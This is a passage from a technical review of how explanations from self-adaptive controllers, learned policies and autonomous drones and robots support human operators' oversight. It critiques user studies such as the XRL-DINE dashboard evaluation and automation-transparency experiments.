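Participants chose which goals the planner had to meet, looked at the resulting plan and tried again. Each goal was worth points, and the best plans earned a bonus of up to £2.50. The other two tasks involved delivery trucks and a Mars rover. For each task, the researchers compared 20 people who could ask questions with 20 who could not.

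People who could ask questions tended to find better combinations of goals. The advantage was clearest in the parent's afternoon task, which was also the most familiar. In the truck task, this group did better on average only after about 12 minutes. In the rover task, it did better on average only for about the first 21 minutes, and people who had used the tool before benefited more than newcomers.

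The comparison is weaker than it looks because the researchers removed people from the explanation group if they asked no questions. In the truck task, they removed 9 of 29 people. The control group had no equivalent test of effort, so the explanation group may have ended up with more motivated participants. Nobody was removed from the parent's afternoon task, but 14 of the 20 people in its explanation group were people who had remained after the removals in the truck task. Comparing everyone by their original assignment, including people who ignored the explanations, would have been fairer and more relevant to companies, whose operators can ignore explanations.

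This experiment measured how well people could steer a planner, which is close to the correction half of oversight, but not whether they would notice that a plan needed correcting. In the control group's comments, thirteen people wanted to know what the rules allowed, for instance whether one truck could leave a package for another to collect, and only seven asked which goals were in conflict. This suggests to designers that operators may need to know what the controller can do before they ask why it didn't do it.

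The explanations of Sukkerd and colleagues have a similar gap, because they give the consequences of an alternative but not what causes them. "This would increase the expected number of collisions by 0.4" doesn't mention the boxes in the corridor, so a reader who knows that someone has moved the boxes can't object. Krarup, Coles and colleagues, in *How Humans Explain the Difference in the Quality of Plans* (2026), look for causes by removing one restriction at a time. If the plan with truck 2 takes longer because a bridge has a weight limit, the gap between the plans should shrink when the program ignores the limit. They measure this as:

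convergence = 1 − (gap without the restriction ÷ original gap)

Suppose the two plans take 30 and 50 minutes with the weight limit, and 30 and 35 minutes without it. Removing the limit cuts the gap from 20 minutes to 5, so convergence is 1 − 5/20, and the limit accounts for 75% of the difference. The researchers also prefer restrictions whose removal leaves the original plan's quality unchanged, because otherwise the explanation would be about a different problem.

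In their study, 20 people explained differences between plans in their own words, and they did so by pointing to restrictions of this kind. The participants wrote explanations but did not use them to judge anything, so the study suggests what to put in an explanation but does not show that including it helps. For SWIM, the cause might be that a new server takes three minutes to boot. An operator can check that, and might know that the company switched to faster machines last week.

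### Explaining a whole space of trade-offs

Contrastive explanations help people find out that the weights are wrong, but not what to change them to. *Explaining quality attribute tradeoffs in automated planning for self-adaptive systems* (Wohlrab, Cámara and colleagues, 2023) addresses this by showing how the plan changes across many possible weights.

In the simple example of the five robot routes, with a minute fixed at $1, the robot chooses B if a collision costs less than about $12, C between $12 and $17, A between $17 and $50, and E above $50. It never chooses D. Someone who sees these thresholds can tell that raising the collision price from $20 to $40 would change nothing, while lowering it to $10 would halve the trip time and add 0.4 expected collisions.

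With more attributes and hundreds of possible decisions, nobody could read such a list, so the method uses machine learning to summarise it:

1. It runs the planner about 200 times with different weights and records each plan and its costs.
2. It finds the variables that account for most of the differences between plans. Principal component analysis does this for numbers such as travel time, and multiple correspondence analysis does it for categories such as "go to location 12".
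3. It groups similar plans into clusters, which a person can then name.
4. It builds a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about the weights that leads to the action the planner would take at a given point.

On a map with 69 locations, the method found four groups of robot plans, which the researchers called fast, balanced, collision-avoidant and intrusiveness-avoidant. They also tested it on DARTSim, an exemplar in which a fleet of drones looks for targets while avoiding being shot down. At one important decision, the drones descend two levels if the weight on survival is below 0.82, hold their altitude between 0.82 and 0.91, and climb one level above that. An operator who raised the weight from 0.5 to 0.8 would see no change in that decision and might conclude that the setting did nothing, even though raising it by another 0.03 would make the drones hold their altitude instead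 of descending.

Wohlrab and colleagues checked whether the method could be applied to the two systems and how much information it removed, but did not test it with people. For the categorical data, it cut the variables from 35 to 25 for the robot and from 80 to 35 for the drones. The two main dimensions retained 78% of the variation between plans for the robot but only 56% for the drones, where it removed more variables. These results don't show whether studying the plots would help a person choose better weights. The researchers say that untrained users might find the plots hard to understand, and suggest a future test in which people look for planted mistakes in the explanations.

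The method is meant for training people to set weights, not for continuous use at runtime. For the robot, a laptop needed 43 seconds to generate the plans and another 20 to draw the plots. A SWIM team could therefore use it offline to find the revenue weight at which the controller starts adding servers before it lowers the dimmer. Wohlrab and colleagues list SWIM among 24 exemplars to which the method might apply, but expect decision trees to simplify less in web systems, which have fewer states. Cámara, Wohlrab and colleagues later reported in *Focusing on What Matters* on using dimensionality reduction in three domains, including planning for service robots.

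Nilsson's master's thesis, *A quality-focused explainability approach for robot mission planning* (2023), which Wohlrab supervised, did involve users. Nilsson built a web tool in which people set the weights and see the best route, the best route for each attribute alone, a list of costs and a short text. He first gave seven people 45 seconds per task to find the best route on a small map by hand. One called it "essentially a guessing game". This gives some idea of how people might do without explanations under time pressure, which Sukkerd and colleagues did not test.

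Seven people, four of whom had also taken part in the first round, then tried the finished tool while thinking aloud. Nilsson reports that they explained the robot's choices better as they used it. The study had no control group, and participants did each task by hand before using the tool, so practice could account for some of the improvement. Only one participant had worked on anything related to self-adaptive systems.

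All seven named the list of costs among their favourite features. The list puts the figures for each route side by side, with the lowest value for each attribute in bold. It resembles the plain table that the robot experiment lacked, and a SWIM team could build one from scores its planner already calculates.

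## A task study of explanations for online reinforcement learning

A planner can list the drawbacks of each option because engineers have described in advance what every action does. A controller that learns while it runs starts without that description. In SWIM, it might add a server to the live site with no information about how much faster pages will load, then receive a reward and adjust its policy. This method, online reinforcement learning, suits systems whose developers can't predict the effects of an adaptation. *Explaining Online Reinforcement Learning Decisions of Self-Adaptive Systems* (Feit, Metzger and Pohl, 2022) gives the example of developers who know that enabling more features will slow a system down but don't know by how much.

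Decisions learned this way are harder to explain. An operator can check a planning controller's traffic forecast, but the learning controllers that Feit and colleagues study have no separate forecast. What the controller has learned about evening spikes, boot times and revenue is mixed together in the weights of one neural network. The policy can also change from week to week, so last week's explanation may no longer be true. Q-learning and SARSA kept the drones' scores in tables that an engineer could look up, but a table needs a limited number of states, and SWIM's traffic and response times vary continuously.

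### Action values

The controller's knowledge consists of action values. The value Q(s, a) estimates the total future reward from taking action a in state s and then following the controller's policy. The controller takes the action with the highest value unless it is experimenting.

After each step, the controller compares its estimate with what happened and moves the estimate towards a target:

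target = r + γ · (value of the best action in the next state)

Here r is the reward just received, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose γ is 0.95. Adding a server brings a reward of 1.0 now and leads to a state worth 20, so its target is 1.0 + 0.95 × 20 = 20.0. Leaving everything alone brings a reward of 1.2 now but leads to a state worth 19, so its target is 1.2 + 0.95 × 19 = 19.25. Adding the server has the higher value even though its immediate reward is lower.

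An action value is therefore a poor explanation on its own. An operator who reads "Adding a server scored 20.0 and no change scored 19.25" can see which action scored higher, but not whether the difference came from faster pages, more revenue or lower costs.

### One learner for each goal

Reward decomposition makes that difference visible by splitting the reward before learning begins. According to *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019), researchers first used it to speed up learning, and only later to explain decisions. The developer writes the reward as a sum of parts that mean something to people, and a separate learner estimates the future total of each part. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the general form, which for SWIM becomes:

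Q(s, a) = Q_satisfaction(s, a) + Q_revenue(s, a) + Q_cost(s, a)

The controller adds the three values for each action and takes the action with the highest sum. During training, each learner's target also accounts for the other learners. Otherwise, the revenue learner would calculate its values as if revenue alone determined every later action, and those values would be based on far more servers than the controller would add.

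The parts have high fidelity because the controller adds them up to make its choice. They don't explain why each learner arrived at its own number. If the revenue learner gives "add server" a value of 9.5, that value comes from a neural network as opaque as the undivided one. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* suggests adding a map of the inputs that mattered most to each part.

Feit and colleagues combined reward decomposition with interestingness elements, a technique that picks out noteworthy moments from a controller's history. Decomposition supplies a chart explaining each decision, and interestingness elements, which provide no explanation on their own, show the operator which decisions to look at. The combined technique is called XRL-DINE, for explainable reinforcement learning with "decomposed interestingness elements", and its dashboard has three special displays.

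The method affected the controller as well as what operators saw. Feit and colleagues chose the weights of the three goals by experiment. Their first criterion was that no goal should dominate so much that the others had no influence, and their second was to stay close to SWIM's original utility function. That function puts the response time limit before everything else, so the controller they explained had somewhat different priorities. A company with a strict limit might not want to relax it to get a more informative chart.

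### Which goal decided?

The first display shows how much each goal contributes to each action. The raw values are hard to compare because one learner's might all lie near 20 and another's near −11. The dashboard therefore also shows relative values, which are each learner's raw values minus its value for its worst action. In this invented example, each cell gives the raw value and then the relative one.

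| Goal | Add server | No change | Remove server |
|---|---|---|---|
| User satisfaction | 21.4 → 3.4 | 22.0 → 4.0 | 18.0 → 0 |
| Revenue | 9.5 → 1.5 | 8.5 → 0.5 | 8.0 → 0 |
| Running costs | −12.0 → 0 | −11.0 → 1.0 | −10.5 → 1.5 |
| Total | 18.9 → 4.9 | 19.5 → **5.5** | 15.5 → 1.5 |

"No change" wins 5.5 to 4.9. The subtraction lowers every total by 14, so it doesn't change their order or the 0.6 gap.

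The cost goal kept the controller from adding a server. Without that goal, "add server" would win by 4.9 to 4.5. The revenue score is 1.0 higher for adding a server, and the cost score is 1.0 higher for no change. Most readers would conclude that the controller left the servers alone to keep users happy, because user satisfaction makes up 4.0 of the winning 5.5, but the satisfaction scores for the two actions differ by only 0.6.

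Feit and colleagues found the same pattern in a real SWIM run. At one step, the system chose to change nothing, with "add server" a close second. Satisfaction had by far the greatest influence on this decision, but "no change" came out ahead only because of the small influence of running costs. A developer can work this out from the bars.

It is less clear that an operator would, because the dashboard's sentences name only one goal as the reason for a decision. If that is the goal with the tallest bar, the sentence for the invented example would be roughly "Adding a server would be better for revenue, but changing nothing is more important at the moment for user satisfaction." This doesn't mention cost, which decided the matter, so an operator who knew that the company didn't mind paying for servers tonight would have no reason to object.

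Feit and colleagues mention a possible remedy, the minimal sufficient explanation, which is the smallest set of goals whose values for the chosen action are enough to beat the best alternative. Here satisfaction contributes 4.0, which is less than 4.9, but adding cost brings the total to 5.0, so the explanation would name both goals. They propose it for systems with many goals and actions, but the example suggests that it is needed even with three goals.

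Another weakness of the relative values is that they depend on actions nobody is considering. Suppose the controller could also lower the dimmer, and that this scored 4.0 lower on revenue than removing a server but was not the worst action for any other goal. The revenue bar for every other action would grow by 4.0. The bar for "no change" would reach 4.5, overtaking satisfaction, and revenue would appear to be the main reason for a decision that revenue counted against. The choice and the gap of 0.6 would stay the same. A chart of the differences between the two best actions would avoid this problem and answer the operator's usual question, "Why not that?", more directly.

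### Overruled goals and turning points

The second display marks decisions that went against one of the goals. For each learner, the program measures how unequal its values for the different actions are. If they are unequal enough, and the controller did not take that learner's best action, the dashboard marks the step and shows the rejected action in the colour of the goal. In the SWIM run, the revenue learner rated adding a server highest for about a dozen steps before the controller added one. An operator who sees the same colour a dozen times in a row can tell that the controller has been giving up revenue for a while, which no single explanation would show. This could expose outdated priorities like those in the Remote Data Mirroring network.

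Feit and colleagues called a marked step an "important interaction". In the later user study, Metzger and colleagues renamed it an "uncertain action", which is easy to misread. The original interestingness element measured a kind of uncertainty by checking whether the controller varied its actions in the same state. The team replaced that measure because a trained controller nearly always repeats the same action, but they later returned to a similar name.

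The new measure shows conflict between goals, not how likely the decision is to be wrong or even how close it was. If revenue strongly favours a new server but satisfaction favours no change by ten times as much, the dashboard can call a clear-cut decision uncertain. If all three learners put "no change" ahead by 0.01, the total margin is only 0.03, yet the dashboard marks nothing because the goals agree. A system could use these marks to alert its operator to conflicts between goals, which is useful when the weights may be wrong, but the marks can't replace the estimate of error that the earlier calculations required.

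The third display marks where a goal reaches a high or a low. A state is a local maximum for revenue if every available action leads to a state with a lower revenue value, and a local minimum if every action leads to a higher one. Suppose the current state is worth 8.0 to the revenue learner and the three possible next states are worth 7.2, 7.5 and 7.8. The current state is then a local maximum, and expected revenue will fall whatever the controller does. An operator who knew this might not blame the next action for the drop.

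Finding these points requires predicting the next state for every action, which the controller never does. XRL-DINE therefore trains another neural network on the controller's stored experience to make these predictions. The highs and lows are only as accurate as that network, so this display has lower fidelity than the bars, which come directly from the decision.

Both kinds of mark have a threshold that limits how many appear. The second display uses the required inequality, 0.3 by default, and the third uses the required gap between the current value and the nearest next one, 0.1 by default. The maximum in the example has a gap of 0.2, so it would appear at the default setting but disappear if the gap threshold were raised to 0.3. Over 62,000 time steps, Feit and colleagues could adjust the inequality threshold to mark anything from almost no decisions to all of them. They treated the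 number of marks as an indirect measure of mental load and said that user studies would be needed to show how useful the information was.

The rest of the dashboard is harder to read than the marks. It plots twelve measurements as lines on one chart, rescaled to fit, so an operator can't read off a response time and compare it with the limit. The line for traffic shows the time between requests, so it falls when traffic rises.

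### The 2023 study

Metzger and colleagues tested the dashboard in January and February 2023 with an online questionnaire. They asked software engineers from universities and companies to complete it in the role of an engineer who wants to understand a learning controller's decisions. Fifty-four people finished it and 23 others completed only part. The analysis covers only those who finished, which may make the results look too favorable if people gave up because they found the dashboard confusing.

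Participants read about SWIM, the controller's goals and actions, and the dashboard, and could go back to this text at any time. After some control questions about what they had read, they used the live dashboard to answer eight single-choice questions about a stretch of 21 time steps. The tasks fell into three groups:

- why the system was in a particular state, which required telling real changes apart from decisions to change nothing
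- why the controller made one decision instead of another, and how certain it was
- which goal the controller was pursuing overall, and which goals lay behind the actions it rejected

On average, participants answered 76% of the questions correctly, compared with 21% for random guessing. If they guessed whenever they didn't know the answer, they knew about 70% of the answers. A third of the participants got all eight questions right, and one got none.

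Participants did worse than average on some of the questions closest to those an operator would ask. Results for single tasks ranged from 61% to 94%, and two of the tasks about why the controller chose one action over another were at 61% and 63%. Participants also spent longer on these two, at about two minutes and one and a half minutes. A correct answer about certainty shows only that a participant had learned what "uncertain" means on the dashboard, not that they could recognise a doubtful decision.

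Participants completed 0.67 tasks correctly per minute, or about 1.5 minutes per correct task, which Metzger and colleagues misreport as two-thirds of a minute. The error matters for an operator with a minute to act, who would have some time left for a decision after two-thirds of a minute but none after 1.5 minutes. Counting both right and wrong answers, a task took 77 seconds on average, and only three of the eight tasks averaged less than a minute. Practice would probably make people faster. The quickest participant answered all eight correctly in under five minutes.

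Only 22 of the 54 participants answered all the control questions correctly, even though these covered basics such as the controller's goals and what each part of the dashboard showed. Those 22 scored 82% on the tasks, which implies about 71% for the other 32. This may mean that the dashboard works even for people who haven't fully understood the introduction, or that some answers could be read off the screen without much understanding. Either way, a company would need to train its operators before relying on the dashboard in an incident.

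Most participants also differed from working operators. Students and researchers made up 82% of the group and people from industry 11%, or about six people. Metzger and colleagues found no significant difference in performance between jobs or degrees, but six people from industry are too few to reveal one.

After the tasks, participants rated the dashboard using the Technology Acceptance Model, the questionnaire that Parra-Ullauri's group had also planned to use. Usefulness ratings were 64% positive and 15% negative, and ease-of-use ratings were 53% positive and 28% negative. Almost a third of participants had trouble learning to operate the dashboard. The best-rated statement, with 72% positive answers, was that the dashboard would make their job easier, but few participants maintain running systems as their job.

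Such ratings are weak evidence of how well people read the explanations. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people could identify the goal of an agent playing Ms. Pacman from one of four types of explanation. Participants' accuracy did not correlate with how easy they found the task or how well they thought they understood the explanation, for any of the four types. They were also generally overconfident.

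The 76% looks better in light of Towers and colleagues' other main result, that only one of their four explanation methods led to more accurate answers than guessing. The tasks and systems were different, so the scores are not comparable, but people given an explanation of a learned policy were far from certain to beat chance.

### The missing control group

All participants in the 2023 study used the XRL-DINE dashboard. Metzger and colleagues decided against a comparison group without it because they considered the comparison unfair. They argue that participants without the dashboard would have had no realistic chance of understanding the controller and could only have guessed, so any difference between the groups would have reflected only that disadvantage.

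This argument is partly right. Nobody can work out a neural network's action values by looking at the website, and a group with no information would have been a weak comparison. But the unfairness they describe is the benefit of the explanation, which the study set out to measure. If people without the dashboard could do no better than 21%, a control group would have confirmed it.

They might well have done better, because people rarely guess at random. Someone who knows how web shops work could correctly guess that the controller was mainly trying to keep users satisfied. For the first group of tasks, a plain log of actions would have supplied much of the answer, because it shows which decisions changed something. *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recommends including a group without explanations in every study, to check whether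 people's answers are close to random or biased in certain cases.

The researchers could also have run a fairer comparison by giving a second group the dashboard without its three special displays. That group would still have seen the measurements, the rewards received for each goal and the list of actions. A third group could have had the reward decomposition bars without the marks. Metzger and colleagues suggest that later work could compare the displays with one another, or XRL-DINE with the two techniques it combines.

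Studies of game-playing and driving agents show that such designs are practical. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (2023) compared reward decomposition, a display of what would have happened if the agent had acted differently, and a combination of the two. The first of its two experiments had 147 participants, including a control group that saw summaries of the agent's behaviour but no explanations of individual decisions.

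*Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) comes closer to testing the idea behind XRL-DINE, since it combined reward decomposition with a selection of informative moments. Participants judged which of an agent's rewards mattered more to its behaviour. Reward decomposition improved their answers in both environments, a Pacman game and a highway. Adding the selected moments brought no overall improvement over decomposition alone, though on the highway it seemed to help when two rewards were almost equally important. If the same holds for SWIM, operators would learn most from the bars, and the marks would mainly save them time, which would still be valuable with thousands of decisions to choose from.

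In the published version of the SWIM study, which appeared in September 2024, Metzger and colleagues split 73 software engineers into a group with access to XRL-DINE and a control group without it. They analysed how well participants answered questions about the controller's decisions, how confident they were in their answers, how useful and easy to use they found the dashboard, and which parts of it they used. The 76% figure comes from the earlier version, which had no control group, so it does not measure an improvement over one.

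The new design can measure what the dashboard adds, and the confidence ratings can show whether people become more confident without becoming more accurate. But the design compares the whole dashboard with no dashboard, so it can't separate the effect of the bars from that of the marks, or show whether a simpler screen would work as well.

*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning: Targets, Methods and Needs* (2025) counted 238 papers on the subject, only 55 of which included a user study. Moll and Dorsch (2025) report in *A systematic review of human-centered explainability in reinforcement learning* that studies rarely measure whether explanations improve people's decisions.

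### Reading decisions and finding faulty ones

The eight tasks in the 2023 study tested whether people could read the controller's decisions correctly, so they measure comprehension, one of the six measures of oversight. No task required people to judge whether a decision was a mistake.

Participants could hardly have answered such a question, because Metzger and colleagues withheld the reward function. They wanted to know whether people could identify the controller's main goal from the dashboard alone, and the function's weights would have revealed it. This was sensible for a test of how well people read the dashboard, but to find a fault, people need to know both what the controller is doing and what it is supposed to do. In the robot experiment, every participant could learn this second part from a price list.

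The omission is surprising because Feit and colleagues designed XRL-DINE for debugging, especially for finding mistakes in the reward function. A natural test would be to plant an error in that function, train the controller on it and see whether engineers with the dashboard find the error more often than those without it.

The reward function for SWIM might serve as a test case because user satisfaction counts for much less in a severe overload than in a mild one, and cost and revenue count for correspondingly more. The reward for satisfaction is 0.5 when the average response time is at most 0.02 seconds and falls steadily to −0.5 at one second. Each further second reduces it by only 0.05. With the weight of 4, cutting the response time from 1 second to 0.5 adds about 2 to the reward for that step. Cutting it from 5 seconds to 4.5 adds 0.1, which is no more than the penalty for making any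 change. The gain would continue in later steps, so the controller may still act.

The satisfaction bars on the dashboard would probably shrink when the site was slowest. An engineer who noticed this and knew what the company wanted would have good reason to change the formula. A fault-finding task could show whether engineers would notice.

Other faults would not show in the bars. Suppose the controller has no data on a traffic rise as long as tonight's, and it estimates the satisfaction value for "no change" at 4.0 when the correct value is 2.0. With the correct value, "no change" would total 3.5, below the 4.9 for "add server". The dashboard shows the learner's own estimate, so the operator sees the same totals as on an ordinary evening, 5.5 and 4.9. Contrastive explanations from planners have a similar limitation, but with a planner the operator can at least inspect the forecast.

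Metzger and colleagues describe a change that would cause errors of this kind. If a company replaced the machines behind its virtual servers with slower, more energy-efficient ones, adding a server would help less than the controller had learned. A controller that has almost stopped experimenting would be slow to detect this, and until then the bars would accurately display its outdated estimates. Some learning methods adapt to such changes more naturally because they directly learn the probability of taking each action. XRL-DINE can't explain those methods because they have no action values to display.

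The team also concentrated on the period after the controller had settled down. Its SWIM example begins at step 22,575, which at one decision a minute would be nearly 16 days after launch. This suits an engineer checking a finished policy, but an operator would also be on duty during those 16 days, when mistakes and experiments are most frequent. Gajcin and colleagues observe more generally that many methods for explaining reinforcement learning are for developers and usually require considerable technical expertise.

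*Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) gives an example of a fault-finding task for a learned policy. Participants gave feedback to an agent in a simple grid world, then judged whether the agent's policy update had made it better or worse. They tended to assume that their feedback had helped. Demonstrations of the old and new policies in situations chosen to highlight their differences reduced this bias and made participants significantly better at telling helpful updates from harmful ones.

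A SWIM team could use the same method whenever an engineer changes a weight or the controller has learned from another week of traffic. The team would replay the previous day's traffic with the old and new policies, then show the operator the few minutes in which they acted differently and the response times that followed. The operator could judge the new policy by its results before it took over the live site, without interpreting action values.

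## Experiments with people supervising automated systems

The hardest part of an operator's job is catching a bad decision while it is taking effect, which comparing two policies the next day does not test. Few researchers have tested operators of self-adaptive software on this task. The closest experiments involve people supervising drones, ships or rescue robots, who have to judge whether the machine's assessment of the situation is wrong.

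### Four drones on one screen

In *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems*, Agrawal and Cleland-Huang (2021) studied search missions with four drones. Each drone adapts without waiting for permission. For example, it flies lower and slower if its camera detects mist, and starts to follow anything it recognises as a person. The human on the loop sees a map, a video feed from each drone, and explanations that pop up whenever a drone changes its behaviour.

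The researchers recorded five missions of about 90 seconds each. Seventy-eight crowd workers each watched one mission in the role of an emergency responder, and seven people with experience of flying or developing drones watched all five. The video froze after a drone gave an explanation. Participants then described what was happening and answered questions about it. The table gives the crowd workers' results.

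| What the drones reported | Situation questions right | Median workload (NASA-TLX) |
|---|---|---|
| One drone: a person (false) | 23% | 66.0 |
| One drone: mist (true) | 62.5% | 72.5 |
| Two drones, short explanations: a person (true), mist (false) | 39.5% | 86.0 |
| Two drones, detailed explanations: a person (true), mist (false) | 32% | 84.5 |
| Two drones: a fault that needs manual control (true), a new route (true) | 49% | 74.0 |

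The third and fourth missions allow a comparison of short and detailed explanations. The short version was a label beside the drone on the map that gave the event and the drone's reaction. The detailed version added a box with frames from the drone's video and changes to the flight. With the short labels, 64% of the crowd workers understood what both drones were doing, compared with 48% with the detailed boxes. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang conclude that detailed explanations reduce awareness in situations like this. They may be right, but with about 16 people per mission, the gap is only two or three people. The researchers also discarded 31 responses as vague or irrelevant, which may have removed the people who understood least and made both percentages too high.

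Detail made almost no difference to workload. A second drone with something to report made much more.

In the first mission, a drone mistook an object on the ground for a person and began to track it. Most of the crowd workers (87.5%) knew what the drone was doing, but they answered only 23% of the questions about the real situation correctly. Five of the seven experts also believed that there was a person. These participants had understood the explanation, but it was wrong. They also reported the lowest workload of the five groups, so a company that monitored only its operators' workload would not have noticed the problem.

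Agrawal and Cleland-Huang take this as evidence that explanations worsened automation bias, the tendency to accept what a machine proposes and overlook evidence against it. The experiment can't show that, because nobody watched the missions without explanations. People might have made the same mistake from the video alone. Participants made ten comments about how hard it was to recognise objects in this mission's video, more than for the other four missions combined.

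When one drone reported something, just over 80% of the crowd workers looked at its video or said they wanted to. When two drones reported at once, most people looked at one feed and only about 20% looked at both. One expert had time to read the details for only one drone.

The screen was also supposed to save attention by showing a detailed explanation only when a drone's confidence was low. In the mission with short labels, one drone reported non-existent mist, but its confidence was high, so the false report got the short label. A SWIM controller that explains only its low-confidence decisions would have the same weakness.

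One alert worked well. When a drone could not carry out its command to return to base, the screen displayed "Needs Manual control" beside a blinking icon, and six of the seven experts noticed and said they would have taken over. The message stated the action needed but gave almost no explanation. This kind of alert can appear only when the drone detects a fault, and the drone that was tracking an object had detected none.

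Participants in this study could not intervene, so it has no response times. Saying "I would have taken over" is also easier than taking over.

### A self-driving car and a hospital robot

Some research on human-machine teams, including *Human-Autonomy Teaming with a Supportive Situation Awareness Model* (Kridalukmana, 2021), involves no human participants. Kridalukmana does give a good example of why drivers who supervise a self-driving car might need explanations. A car approaches a traffic light and keeps going, either because it has recognised a green light or because it hasn't recognised the colour and has no car in front to follow. The driver feels the same steady speed in both cases, but should brake in the second.

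Kridalukmana's method produces a different explanation for each case. In the second case, the driver would learn that the car is continuing and will probably not obey the light, because it hasn't recognised the signal and there is no vehicle ahead. The method stores the car's information about the scene in a network of facts, such as "the light is unknown" and "there is a car in front", and traces the car's action back to the facts that led to it.

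The evaluation measured how much searching this takes. In three traffic-light scenarios, the program visited three or four nodes of the network, while an older method that retraces the executed program logic visited 17 to 33. In three overtaking scenarios, the program visited three to six nodes and the older method 45 to 59. No driver read the explanations. *Self-Explaining Abilities of an Intelligent Agent for Transparency* (2022) reports on the same method in the driving simulator Carla. Its abstract lists "a lower cognitive workload" among the findings but mentions no drivers.

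A quicker search is useful to a driver with seconds to react, but it doesn't show that the driver would brake. The traffic-light example also depends on the car detecting that it can't read the signal. If the car mistook red for green, its explanation would wrongly report a green light.

*Explainable Human-Machine Teaming using Model Checking and Interpretable Machine Learning* (Bersani, Camilli and colleagues, 2023) presents EASE, which is intended to improve trust between people and machines. Its tests also involved no people. They simulated a hospital robot that escorts a patient to a waiting room, fetches equipment with a doctor and then brings the patient to the doctor, using mathematical models of the patient and the doctor. For instance, a "focused" patient starts walking when prompted 99% of the time.

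Before the robot starts work, EASE uses a model checker to run many simulations for each of several hundred combinations of factors, such as the patient's health and the robot's speed and battery charge, and to label each combination a success or a failure. EASE then trains a classifier on these labels. While the robot works, the classifier predicts whether the current job will succeed, and standard explanation methods show which factors matter most.

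In one case, EASE put the chance of success at 2.8% and gave the robot's speed of 40 centimetres per second as the main reason. With the speed raised to 85, the estimate rose to 96.9%. The model checker's results agreed with both estimates. An operator could use an explanation like this immediately, because operators can change the robot's speed.

The classifier is also fast enough to use during an incident. It took 72 microseconds per prediction on average, while the model checker took more than seven minutes. It was wrong in 25 of about 500 test cases. The mistakes that matter most for oversight are failures that it predicts as successes, because the operator then gets no warning. It made this mistake in 13 of 307 failures, or 4.2%. Bersani and colleagues report 2.6% because they divide by all the test cases.

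These results show that EASE can quickly produce a warning that is usually correct, but they can't show whether a nurse supervising three robots would read it, believe it and change the speed in time.

### Firefighting and rescue robots

*Influence of Global Explanations on Human Supervision and Trust in Agent* (Pandeva, 2024), a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, reports an experiment with forty participants, nearly all aged 19 to 24. They worked with a simulated robot to rescue victims from a burning office building. The robot made some decisions itself and left morally sensitive ones, such as whether to send a firefighter into a dangerous room, to the participant. It calculated a sensitivity score for each decision from conditions such as temperature and the spread of smoke, and handed over any decision whose score exceeded a threshold. Participants could also take a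 decision away from the robot or give one back.

Twenty participants saw local explanations, which often included a chart of how each condition contributed to the score for a particular decision. The other 20 saw global explanations, which gave a general rule for how the robot allocates decisions. The two groups did not differ significantly in their trust in the robot's ability, their trust in its morals, their satisfaction, or how often they took decisions away from it.

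The study is too small to support Pandeva's suggestion that the two types of explanation are comparably effective. With 20 people per group, a difference had to be about 0.9 standard deviations, which is large, for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Both groups also had explanations, and participants had little reason to correct the robot because it performed capably and consistently. The thesis did not measure error detection, workload or response times.

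Some of the global explanations were also poor. In one situation, the robot's explanation for handing over a decision was that the score was above the threshold, which happens in 30.77% of cases in such conditions. This tells the participant that the robot usually doesn't hand over in those conditions, but not why it did this time. A SWIM operator would have the same trouble if the controller didn't add a server during a rapid rise and the explanation was "In rapid rises, the controller adds a server in 70% of cases." Rules like this seem better suited to training, where they can teach an operator what is normal.

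An earlier Delft thesis, *Exploring the effect of the information amount in explanation* (Zhou, 2023), tested whether the amount of detail in explanations should match people's gaming expertise, since experienced gamers might cope with more. In the study, 42 people carried out a simulated search and rescue task with an artificial teammate that gave more or less detailed explanations. Zhou found no evidence that matching the detail to expertise improved their experience. Participants who felt a higher workload were less satisfied with the explanations, so low satisfaction scores may partly reflect workload.

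### Showing more and explaining more

Specialists in human factors, the study of how people work with equipment, have run larger and better controlled experiments on what they call automation transparency. The term covers both displaying what a system perceives and explaining why it chose an action. A widely used model by Chen and colleagues (2014) divides it into three levels. For the fallen dimmer in SWIM, they might look like this:

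| Level | What the display adds | SWIM example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Goals and intentions | "Dimmer to 70% to keep response time under 750 ms" |
| 2 | Reasoning | "A new server needs three minutes to boot, and the spike should end in two" |
| 3 | Expected outcome | "Response time back under the limit within a minute, with fewer recommendations until 20:04" |

*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) compared the first level with all three together in an experiment on uninhabited military vehicles. In each mission, the 131 students each had up to 25 seconds to choose which of two vehicles to send. They had to consider travel time, fuel and visibility to the enemy, each weighted differently, and allow for conditions such as rain along the route. A program recommended one of the vehicles and was right 75% of the time.

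Every student completed 100 missions with each display. The simpler one showed how the program had assessed the importance of the three concerns. The fuller one also showed which conditions the program had taken into account and how it predicted they would affect each vehicle. With the fuller display, students used the advice more accurately, decided faster, reported a lower workload and trusted the program more.

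The extra information did not slow people down, which is encouraging for operators with little time. The comparison is also fair, because the map, the weights and the weather symbols were on the screen in both conditions. The fuller display therefore mostly saved people from working out the effects themselves. A student who saw a rain symbol on the route but no mention of rain in the program's reasoning would have had a good reason to reject its advice.

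About half of the students also saw whether the program was "somewhat" or "highly" confident. The students paid attention to these labels, but the labels brought no overall benefit. When confidence was lower, students rejected more of the wrong advice but also more of the right advice, took longer and found the work harder. A SWIM screen that only marks a decision as doubtful could have the same effect. Telling the operator what to check, such as the length of the spike, might avoid it.

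*Calibrating reliance on automated advice* (2025) found the same benefits of higher transparency for accuracy, decision time, workload and trust. It also tested feedback designed to match people's trust to the program's reliability. The feedback did not make their use of the advice more accurate or increase the benefit of transparency.

Students differ greatly from professional operators. For *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues instead recruited 34 nautical navigators, who interpreted information from a system that steers ships away from collisions and groundings. Van de Merwe's dissertation, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, reports that transparency affected task performance in collision avoidance and situation awareness (perceiving what is happening, understanding it and anticipating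 what comes next), but not mental workload. Interpreting a display is only part of supervision, so these results are better evidence of whether navigators understand the system than of whether they would take control in time.

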